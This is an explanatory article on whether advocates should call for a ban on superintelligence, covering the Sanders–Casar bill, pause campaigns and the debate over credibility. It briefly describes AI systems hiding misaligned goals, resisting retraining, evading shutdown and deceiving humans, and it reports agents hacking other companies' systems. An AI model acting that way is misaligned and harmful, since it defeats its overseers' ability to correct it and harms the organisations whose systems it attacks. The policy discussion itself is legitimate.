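# The Political and Credibility Costs of Calling for a Ban on Advanced AI

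## What is being asked for, and by whom

Campaigns for a ban on advanced AI ask governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks, or to indefinitely halt the training of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Most campaigners believe that such systems could kill or disempower humanity. The demand reached a wide public in 2023, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would write it into US federal law. People who share the campaigners' fear disagree about whether to call for a ban. Some think it alienates officials, researchers and voters, and so weakens the credibility that advocates need to pass milder safety laws. Others think that advocates should tell the public plainly what they want, or that the extreme demand makes milder laws easier to pass.

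Suppose an advocate is lobbying a legislator on the committee that handles AI. She has thirty minutes and probably won't get another meeting that year. She thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would end in catastrophe. She can ask the legislator to back a ban, which she believes the danger calls for, or independent audits of the largest developers, which the legislator may well vote for but which she thinks would fall short. The dispute is over how asking for a ban affects her chances of getting the audits, and the chances of the next advocate who meets with the legislator.

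Advocates of a ban expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of this view, set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing in its goals, so its aims can differ from the ones they wanted. With a weak system, they can notice the difference and retrain. A system that outthinks them could hide the difference or resist retraining, so there may be no second attempt. Anyone who accepts this argument will see little use in audits, because finding out that a model is dangerous doesn't teach anybody how to build a safe one, and will want a ban to allow time to learn how.

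The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the worry to debates early in this century, when Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that self-improving AI could outrun human oversight. Not all supporters of a ban share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in the worst outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

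Arguments about whether to ask legislators for a ban often refer to the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without looking extreme. The term is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. Audits of AI developers are well inside the window. Much of the disagreement is over whether a ban is too, and whether asking for one shifts the window or only makes the asker look extreme.

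Credibility is other people's readiness to believe an advocate's claims and trust her judgement. The debate often confuses belief in her claims with trust in her judgement. An official may doubt her forecasts because an earlier one failed, or he may accept them and still conclude from her proposal that she has no sense of what a government can do. Political capital is the goodwill, favours and attention that someone can use to get a thing done. An advocate uses up some of hers when she takes a scarce meeting, as does a legislator when he sponsors a bill that his party's leaders dislike and then needs their help with another. A movement can have little credibility among machine learning researchers and still have plenty of political capital with politicians whose voters agree with it.

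### The demands, from mildest to strongest

The milder proposals ask for reporting and audits. The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July 2026, is a typical example. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing. But the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

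That power resembles a conditional pause, a commitment to stop only if a model shows a named dangerous capability or lacks a named safeguard. Until now the best-known conditional pauses have been company promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic, in 2023, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The sponsors quote these to accuse the companies of breaking their word, so the selection is one-sided. Still, such promises are weak because the company that makes one also decides whether its condition has been met. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar objects that rules based on a firm's own risk tolerance are "not how this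 works in any other industry".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. His essay of 12 September 2026 also urged slower AI development in general, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Ban advocates worry about recursive self-improvement too. Casar told reporters that his bill targets it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but he wants to prohibit it rather than delay it.

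The first demand to win worldwide attention was for a temporary pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the labs would not stop voluntarily, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter explicitly exempted other AI development. The request was moderate compared with later ones, though few people saw it that way.

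PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the same spring, calls for a halt with no fixed end date. It proposes an international treaty and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would have to approve the training of the most powerful general models before it began. The halt would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and nobody can say when that would be. The movement calls its demand a pause and intends it as one, but a legislator could reasonably understand it as an open-ended halt.

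The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, instead leaves ordinary frontier training untouched. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Such a short statement could attract so varied a group partly because it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how an inspector would recognise a forbidden training run before it finished.

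Yudkowsky and Soares answer those questions with the most demanding of the proposals. They want a treaty among the major powers that would put all large concentrations of advanced computing chips under international monitoring. As a cautious limit, they suggest making it illegal to have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside monitored sites. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques, because better techniques let a smaller cluster do the work of a large one. If a state built a rogue data centre and ignored every warning, they would want the other powers to destroy it.

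National legislators have since taken up the cause. The British Labour MP Alex Sobel has brought a bill on superintelligence to Parliament, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is before the US Congress. The table lists the American bill alongside the other demands.

| Demand | What would stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | Nothing, unless a regulator blocks a particular model or company | Does not arise |
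| Conditional pauses | One company's work, if a named danger appears | When the named safeguard is in place |
| Amodei's waiting period | Recursive self-improvement | At the end of the period |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training of the most powerful general models, worldwide | When developers can show safety and democratic control |
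| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence | On scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, 2025 | Large unmonitored computing clusters and research into more efficient AI | No date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence, for good; other advanced AI, for a time | For other advanced AI, once a new department has staff and rules |

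### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

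The definition of superintelligence changed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first one-page summary, covered any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. On the day they published it, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning. Anyone who took Brockman at his word could have argued that the bill outlawed a product already on the market. The version they introduced is narrower. The press release, which Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".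 Both versions also count a system as superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The bill also has a separate provision on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which may matter sooner than the definition does. Roll Call lists among them the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, a Hong Kong report on the draft, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Sanders's office argued on 3 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. If that is right, some existing models already show a precursor. It is less clear how strict the provision would be. Roll Call and HK01 describe a prohibition on systems with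 these traits, but according to the sponsors' summary the new department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed them.

Alongside the permanent ban, the proposal includes a temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the threshold from the sponsors' section-by-section summary as 10^25 or more operations in training. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. The threshold is low for 2026. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, so the pause would cover roughly the models the 2023 letter sought to pause and nearly all frontier models since. An earlier federal testing bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial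 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and allowed the responsible secretary to propose a new definition by rule.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules. The sponsors call the pause temporary, but the text as Stan describes it sets no end date. Its length would depend on an administration's willingness to create the department. The president would appoint the department's secretary, so a president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving the post empty. One who wanted the pause over could appoint a compliant secretary and accept weak rules. After the pause, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and win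 approval before public release.

The bill's penalties depend on the offender's role. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, forfeit its assets and intellectual property, and face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors' summary likens the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the comparison to press coverage.

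The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using export controls to stop others from building it. The domestic pause would begin whether or not those agreements were in place, and Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to that.

The day after the November 2026 midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House backers, called for a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Landes notes that these are three separate requests. One legislator might accept a department with power over model releases, hesitate over a pause and refuse the ban. Another might accept a ban on a system that does not yet exist but refuse a pause that would stop companies in his state next month. Campaigners who ask for "the Sanders bill" ask for all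 of it, and the part that sounds most extreme may not be the part that would cost the industry most. As of November the bill was still in committee.

### The organisations

Four organisations do most of the campaigning. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, relies on volunteers who hold protests and write to their representatives. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, does the same work in the United States. London-based ControlAI concentrates on legislators, briefing them in person and asking them to declare support in public. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, whereas most other proposed bans do not specify a duration.

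The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the four. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 under another name, and Soares is its president. For most of its history it did technical research on alignment, but it concluded that this research would not succeed in time. Since 2024 it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public to stop frontier development. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, has a broader agenda. Besides the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, it has backed ordinary regulation, so it has asked for a prohibition in one document and for audits in another.

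Many groups with similar fears do not ask for a ban. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. METR, a research non-profit, measures what frontier models can do and does not campaign for prohibition. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the Sanders and Casar bill. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier he had made an ambitious request himself, calling on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal to end the AI race.

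## The view that demanding a ban costs more than it gains

Many people who make this case want tighter control of AI companies, and some would welcome a well-designed halt. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, advised campaigners to copy the English groups that oppose new housing. These groups rarely admit to opposing houses. They ask for houses that are affordable, suit the neighbours and don't harm wildlife, and these conditions can still stop a development. Clare considers the Campaign to Protect Rural England the most effective of these groups because its lobbying in the 1940s helped create a planning system that grants permission sparingly. He recommends that AI campaigners ask for safety audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports, compensation for displaced workers, and a requirement that companies prove a model safe before releasing it.

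Readers who replied to Clare doubted the history. One wrote that the successful campaigns against genetically modified crops and other technologies had openly named what they wanted to stop. Another pointed out that if no company can yet prove a very powerful model safe, Clare's rule amounts to a pause. In that case the milder wording wins over only the legislators who haven't realized this, and they may not trust the advocate once they do.

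Clare's argument is about how much a demand can win. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, went further in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* and argued that campaigning does damage even when it wins nothing. He wrote in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and opposed the whole effort to build a popular movement around AI safety. In his view, a movement would need a bigger demand, such as a ban, because transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too small to rally a crowd.

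### Officials stop listening

Few people outside a small circle of experts know the arguments about AI risk, but protests get news coverage, so Leicht expects officials to form their idea of "AI safety" from the protests. An official would then associate a researcher who asks for a meeting about audits with the protesters he saw outside a company's office. Shared donors make this association easy. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded safety groups and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the big donors.

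He knows the research on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates, and reads it as showing that radicals help when the public can tell the two groups apart. He thinks the public is unlikely to do so when the same donors fund both. Some sympathisers share his distaste for the protests. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one contributor called the group's chants against named company heads "juvenile and unserious".

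If Leicht is right, moderate groups should find meetings harder to get after a loud campaign, and groups that share donors with the protesters should suffer most. He gives no figures for either. PauseAI replies in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that access isn't the main obstacle. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but couldn't act without public support. In the comments, a volunteer describes how a small national chapter helps newcomers email their MPs and sends an experienced member along to a first meeting. So some politicians still meet people who want a halt. But these are anecdotes from an interested party, and they don't show whether the auditors' advocate gets her thirty-minute meeting.

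Leicht also fears that donor-funded organising could discredit the public support that safety measures already have. A legislator who gets 5,000 calls about AI cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the wider mood they suggest, and the calls are no evidence of that mood if he suspects that donors organised them. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike out a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which a higher level of government forbids a lower one to regulate. Leicht credits the result to opposition that looked spontaneous and that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn brought to Washington. If safety donors had already been building a movement on the populist right, he argues, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls as bought. He adds that PauseAI did join that fight, and that its involvement would have mattered if Bannon's push had been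 smaller.

One reader, who had come to the subject from outside, replied indignantly to Leicht that a small group in San Francisco should not decide who may hold an opinion on it. The reply misses Leicht's point about tactics, but it is slight evidence against him, since some of the people he expects officials to dismiss as manufactured evidently joined on their own.

### Opponents get something to quote

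A popular movement needs awkward allies and simple slogans, and some of its members will say foolish things. Leicht expects opponents to blame all of this on anyone who proposes a safety rule. He developed the point in *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, a week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. There he argues that the danger comes from moderates as well as opponents, because legislators who want to look careful about AI without looking hostile to business can do so most easily by condemning the pause.

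A weakness of that argument is that a legislator who condemns the pause to make his own proposal look reasonable is still putting forward a proposal, which might delight an advocate whose real aim is audits. Leicht's answer is that radicals help only moderates who share their goals, and that here there are none. He writes that within hours of the data-centre bill's introduction, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman were calling the idea "idiocy" and "China First", and nobody offered a gentler version. The FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend development, looks much like the moderate counterpart he couldn't find, although neither his essay nor the bill shows whether pause campaigners helped bring it about.

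To test whether calls for a ban reduce support for measures such as audits, one would look for legislators who changed their votes because of those calls. Good evidence would be a wavering legislator who had been ready to support audits but backed away because the people asking for them, or people he took to be the same, had also asked for a ban. It isn't enough that opponents of audits quote a demand for a ban, because without that quotation they would use another.

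### The demand outlives the technology

People join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and they judge its leaders by how faithfully they hold to that demand, so changing it can feel like betrayal. Leicht thinks this is fatal in AI policy, where the useful rule depends on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training rather than later refinement. He thinks a pause at GPT-4's level of ability and a threshold around 10^25 training operations are already unworkable.

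Road safety campaigners have an easier time because they can count deaths, while nobody can count extinctions avoided. If deaths stay high after seat belts become compulsory, they can turn to car design or speed limits and show their members that the mission hasn't changed. Leicht also draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons by never changing its one demand. Once the campaign had won, the UK Independence Party couldn't transfer that support to anything else.

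Campaigns would then be likely to keep old thresholds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is consistent with this, since it used 10^25 operations as the trigger for its pause a year after Leicht called that threshold unworkable. However, legislators and their staff wrote the bill, not a mass membership. The Future of Life Institute is a counterexample because it dropped the GPT-4 limit from its 2025 statement, but it works through signatories and had no members to persuade. PauseAI does have members, and it avoids the problem by naming no number. Its phrase "most powerful general models" won't go out of date, but a regulator would still have to decide which models it covers.

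Supporters of conditional pauses similarly argue that almost anyone can agree that a company shouldn't continue with a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and that agreeing requires nothing of the company today. But they say the public takes in perhaps five words of a campaign's message, too few to include the conditions, so people hear a demand to stop now, which meets far more resistance. Defenders of a fixed limit reply that nobody can write a clear test for "too dangerous" and that treaties take years, so governments need a crude cutoff while they build a body able to judge. Critics respond that a cutoff at GPT-4 already judges anything above GPT-4 to be too dangerous, and they think that judgement is poor. The two sides disagree largely about whether regulators will have reliable tests before they need them.

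### Laboratories work on their image

Some researchers who want a conditional pause oppose public campaigns for any pause. They believe that the best alignment work happens inside the leading companies, and that most of it is technical and hard to explain. Pressure from people who can't judge that work gives a company a reason to spend on what they can see. Under Goodhart's law, once people reward a measure, others improve the measure and neglect what it stood for. At the extreme, a company could replace its safety researchers with compliance officers and a publicity department.

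Governments may do the same. Suppose the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour. Legislators could regulate the method heavily, and companies might respond by letting AI systems improve themselves, which could be far more dangerous. There are real examples in environmental policy, where bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power looked green but did little good or some harm.

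These researchers concede that public pressure gets more done. They also accept that a crude demand from outside can strengthen a subtler negotiator inside, but they think this works only when the right policy is already clear. One could test their worry by comparing companies before and after a burst of public attention. If the worry is correct, companies should publish more commitments and hire more communications staff while their technical safety teams lose people or computing power.

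The comparison also has to include what companies do without outside pressure. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that Sam Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. If Sanders and Casar are right that companies have broken their promises to pause, those promises were already partly for show before any mass campaign existed.

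People who hold this view also worry about who will join the field. If AI safety attracts the people who understand the models best, talented engineers will keep joining, and governments will have competent staff to hire when voters demand regulation. If it comes to resemble the environmental movement, it may gain members but lose engineers, and some of its members may come to oppose useful alignment research because it also helps companies build stronger models. Critics point out that environmentalists also won national laws and moved large sums into clean energy, and that a friendly, technically admired field could be too slow.

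This argument depends largely on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Someone who expects it in fifteen years has good reason to protect relations with engineers and may see little use in a pause now, while someone who expects it in three will think a good reputation would help too late.

### Someone else writes the ban

The last internal objection supposes that the campaign succeeds. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that a pause could pass Congress only with votes from both the populist left and the populist right. That coalition includes people who care about jobs, electricity, inequality or the behaviour of technology companies. Most of these causes have larger constituencies than extinction risk does, so negotiators would trade away the details that matter for safety. The same groups worked well together against preemption, but stopping a bill is much easier than agreeing on the text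 of one.

The treaty is the part of a ban most likely to be dropped. It would take years, and politicians hoping to run in the 2028 primaries want a victory sooner. Leicht expects them to pass a domestic moratorium and promise a treaty later. If only the United States stopped, chips, money and engineers would move to countries that hadn't, possibly less democratic ones. A partial pause could also make progress more abrupt once it ended. If training stopped for ten years while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, companies would restart with sixteen times as much per dollar, and might make in one jump the progress that would otherwise have been gradual.

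The Sanders and Casar bill supports part of this, since its pause would not wait for a treaty. Leicht's forecast about capture has held up less well. Sanders moved from a bill about data centres to one about superintelligence and loss of control, which is the safety campaigners' own subject. If concerns about jobs and electricity were displacing concern about extinction, he should have moved in the opposite direction.

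A comment on the rebuttal *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out an error in Leicht's prediction that a captured pause would lack export controls. The commenter noted that the data-centre bill already contained them, in a clause that would ban sales of advanced American chips to countries without laws against existential risk. Leicht mentions the clause elsewhere in his essay but thinks it inadequate, because supply chains can move and some countries already hold plenty of chips. The correction doesn't answer that objection, but it does seem to weaken his claim that negotiators would drop such controls.

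A broader reply is that the coalition will form whether or not safety advocates join it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges them to guide the existing anger, and warns that condescendingly correcting people's mistakes about data centres does more harm than good. Leicht partly agrees, admitting that something like the data-centre bill was bound to come. He would still keep safety organisations out of the coalition and rely on narrow groups with their own credible cause, such as Encode, which has combined its youth advocacy with laws on child sexual abuse material. He wants transparency rules first, then independent audits, then targeted rules for whatever the audits uncover.

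That programme assumes there's time to carry it out. Leicht says his case holds even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, but he also thinks the present course is lucky because several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the chip supply, and scarce hardware limits sudden jumps. A reader who believes this course ends in disaster will be much less worried about disrupting it.

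### Critics who reject the alarm itself

In September 2026 several writers in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning American magazine, made a different complaint, that the cost falls on people whom AI companies are harming now. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, describe "mass panic" in Washington after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They want Congress to use existing laws. They suspect that panic helps the largest companies, which were asking for permission to coordinate a slowdown, which antitrust law normally restricts. Cooper (2026), in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, accuses safety advocates of taking over the policy debate with scenarios to which nobody can assign a realistic probability. Moran (2026), in *What Congress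 Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants legislators to rebuild the in-house technical staff that Newt Gingrich dismantled in 1995, so that they don't have to rely on either side's experts.

On this view, talk of extinction competes for attention with the harms AI already causes. Committees have limited hearing time and regulators have limited staff, so time spent on extinction leaves less for fraud or monopoly. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that in 2023 existential concerns often eclipsed the harms companies were already causing and drew attention away from enforcing the law. If so, enforcement cases and hearings on present harms should have fallen as talk of extinction rose. A fall alone wouldn't confirm this, because the institute also describes a general turn against regulation, which would have reduced enforcement anyway.

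Cooper's contrast between speculative and present dangers is also less clear than he suggests. He attributes the sudden alarm to episodes in which AI agents hacked other organisations' systems, and those are present harms. His complaint is not specific to a ban, either. An advocate who asks only for audits against catastrophic risk relies on the same forecasts, so he would presumably find her just as unconvincing.

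Alarm can also lead to poorly planned action. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* recounts how Anthropic urged governments to create an authority that could block unsafe models, and how in June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to make the company cut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The article calls the order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" and suggests that the episode left the industry wanting a predictable legal process, which is roughly what Anthropic had asked for.

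## The view that safety advocates should say plainly that they want a ban

Clare and Leicht advise people who might welcome a halt to ask for something smaller. Some campaigners consider this a polite way of deceiving the public and think it also fails as a tactic. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made the accusation most bluntly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour later devised ControlAI's lobbying campaign. When they discussed a moratorium with safety researchers, investors and politicians, they kept hearing the same reasoning. People thought stopping AI progress would be best but infeasible, feared that endorsing a stop would make officials take them less seriously on feasible proposals, and decided to be "tactical" without telling outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people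 is lying, whatever the motive.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a kind of conditional pause in which a company promises to tie further scaling to safeguards. They claimed that many safety researchers praised these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would stop. Others then told them that their view was a minority one. They complained that Dario Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme version of an extreme position, so each cautious colleague made it harder for the next person to be candid. They wanted Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, to announce that a sane world would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence, and that without such a stop there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

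### Whom the duty of candour binds

Several readers thought "lying" was the wrong word. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and deceives nobody unless she denies wanting $20. By that test, an advocate can ask for audits without deceiving anyone, provided she doesn't hide that she would prefer a ban. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour recounts a correspondent's argument that an omission can't itself be a lie, because witnesses must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. Alfour found this disappointing. The oath is weak support for the argument, since courts ask for the whole truth because omissions mislead.

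A more damaging reply was that many of the accused might not hold the belief. One reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy, or in company safety teams, would agree with the sentence Leahy and Alfour had written for them. If not, a demand for honesty would treat real disagreement as evidence of dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour had called the silence of Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop scaling policies, the loudest of all. As another reader noted, Christiano published his views on a pause that same day, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who had been helping companies adopt such policies, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon by current methods. He was open about the danger and still promoted the policies that Leahy and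 Alfour blamed.

Nate Soares revived the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). A commenter who put the risk at about 25% replied that he could not honestly say the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because in many possible futures a coalition for stopping would make things worse. He compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime, who had a point, though a great deal depended on how the regime ended. Another reader answered that people with his view often tell outsiders only that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would stop if they could do it safely. The commenter conceded that he had sometimes done this, and said he now tries to add that he wishes people just wouldn't build advanced AI.

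Advocates who are unsure about a ban can be candid too, but an honest account of their view makes a poor slogan. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that protests built on hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people. A commenter on *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* thought the dispute over honesty comes down to a dispute over the danger itself, because people who share a speaker's estimate of the risk also tend to accept how the speaker talks about it.

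An advocate who believes that only a ban would be enough can still ask for audits, but she shouldn't leave an official thinking that audits would be enough. Soares describes something similar in a footnote, where a speaker tells a senator plainly and politely what she believes, offers to explain why, and works with him in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. Leicht could accept all of this and still object that an official who hears that she prefers a ban will group her with the protesters.

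### Whether hedging loses trust

Soares thinks officials can tell when an advocate is holding something back. His example is SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and give the bill powers to match. The legislature weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares noticed that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as something that would help China or protect established companies from competitors. He thought they saw it as a fight over an ordinary industry, which he found understandable because people who expect human extinction don't usually ask for measures as mild as annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each took the same events as confirming their own view, so the episode could not show which of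 them was right.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, asked in the comments who would have switched from opposing a stronger bill to supporting it. The AI companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047 surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he remembered telling the drafters his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might have improved his memory. An advocate who wants audits this year would see that as a large concession. His case depends on what happens in later years. In his view, someone who talks only about bioweapons now, and says in twelve months that everyone is going to die, will have used up credibility she needs.

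Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, which one of Leahy and Alfour's readers brought up, shows how this can happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then moved on to jobs, as did Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When pressed, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world". The reader thought that gaps like this between earlier warnings and testimony lead critics to dismiss warnings of extinction as marketing. But Altman was selling the product he had warned about, and an official might be more forgiving of a campaigner who asked for too little.

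MIRI, where Soares is president, chose to say plainly that it wants a ban, although people had advised it to stay inside the Overton window and save up credibility. MIRI (2024) gave three reasons in its communications strategy: plenty of other groups already bargained and built coalitions, audiences were numb to political manoeuvring, and only a blunt message would move governments to act on the necessary scale. It accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" but expected to keep its reputation for straight talking. That reputation might help officials believe that MIRI is sincere without doing much to make them trust its judgement.

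Soares cited the early reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. This suggests that blunt talk can win private agreement, but it is weaker evidence about votes, since a retired general risks much less by endorsing a book than a member of Congress does.

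### Telling officials about the danger

Alfour built ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan on the idea that officials can't act on a danger nobody has described to them, and he defended that idea in February 2026 in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. He thinks most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, yet most policy groups worry about how to persuade them. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest part, because people already care about staying alive. The "spectre" of his title is the safety community's habit of finding respectable reasons to do anything other than tell politicians about the danger.

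The four stages of his method are attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets the public's attention through advertising and politicians' attention through cold emails, then briefs politicians in person. It largely skips persuasion. Action takes more work, because a single legislator has little power and staff must find something specific she can do. Alfour reported that in little more than a year the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 had supported its campaign. He also credited the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

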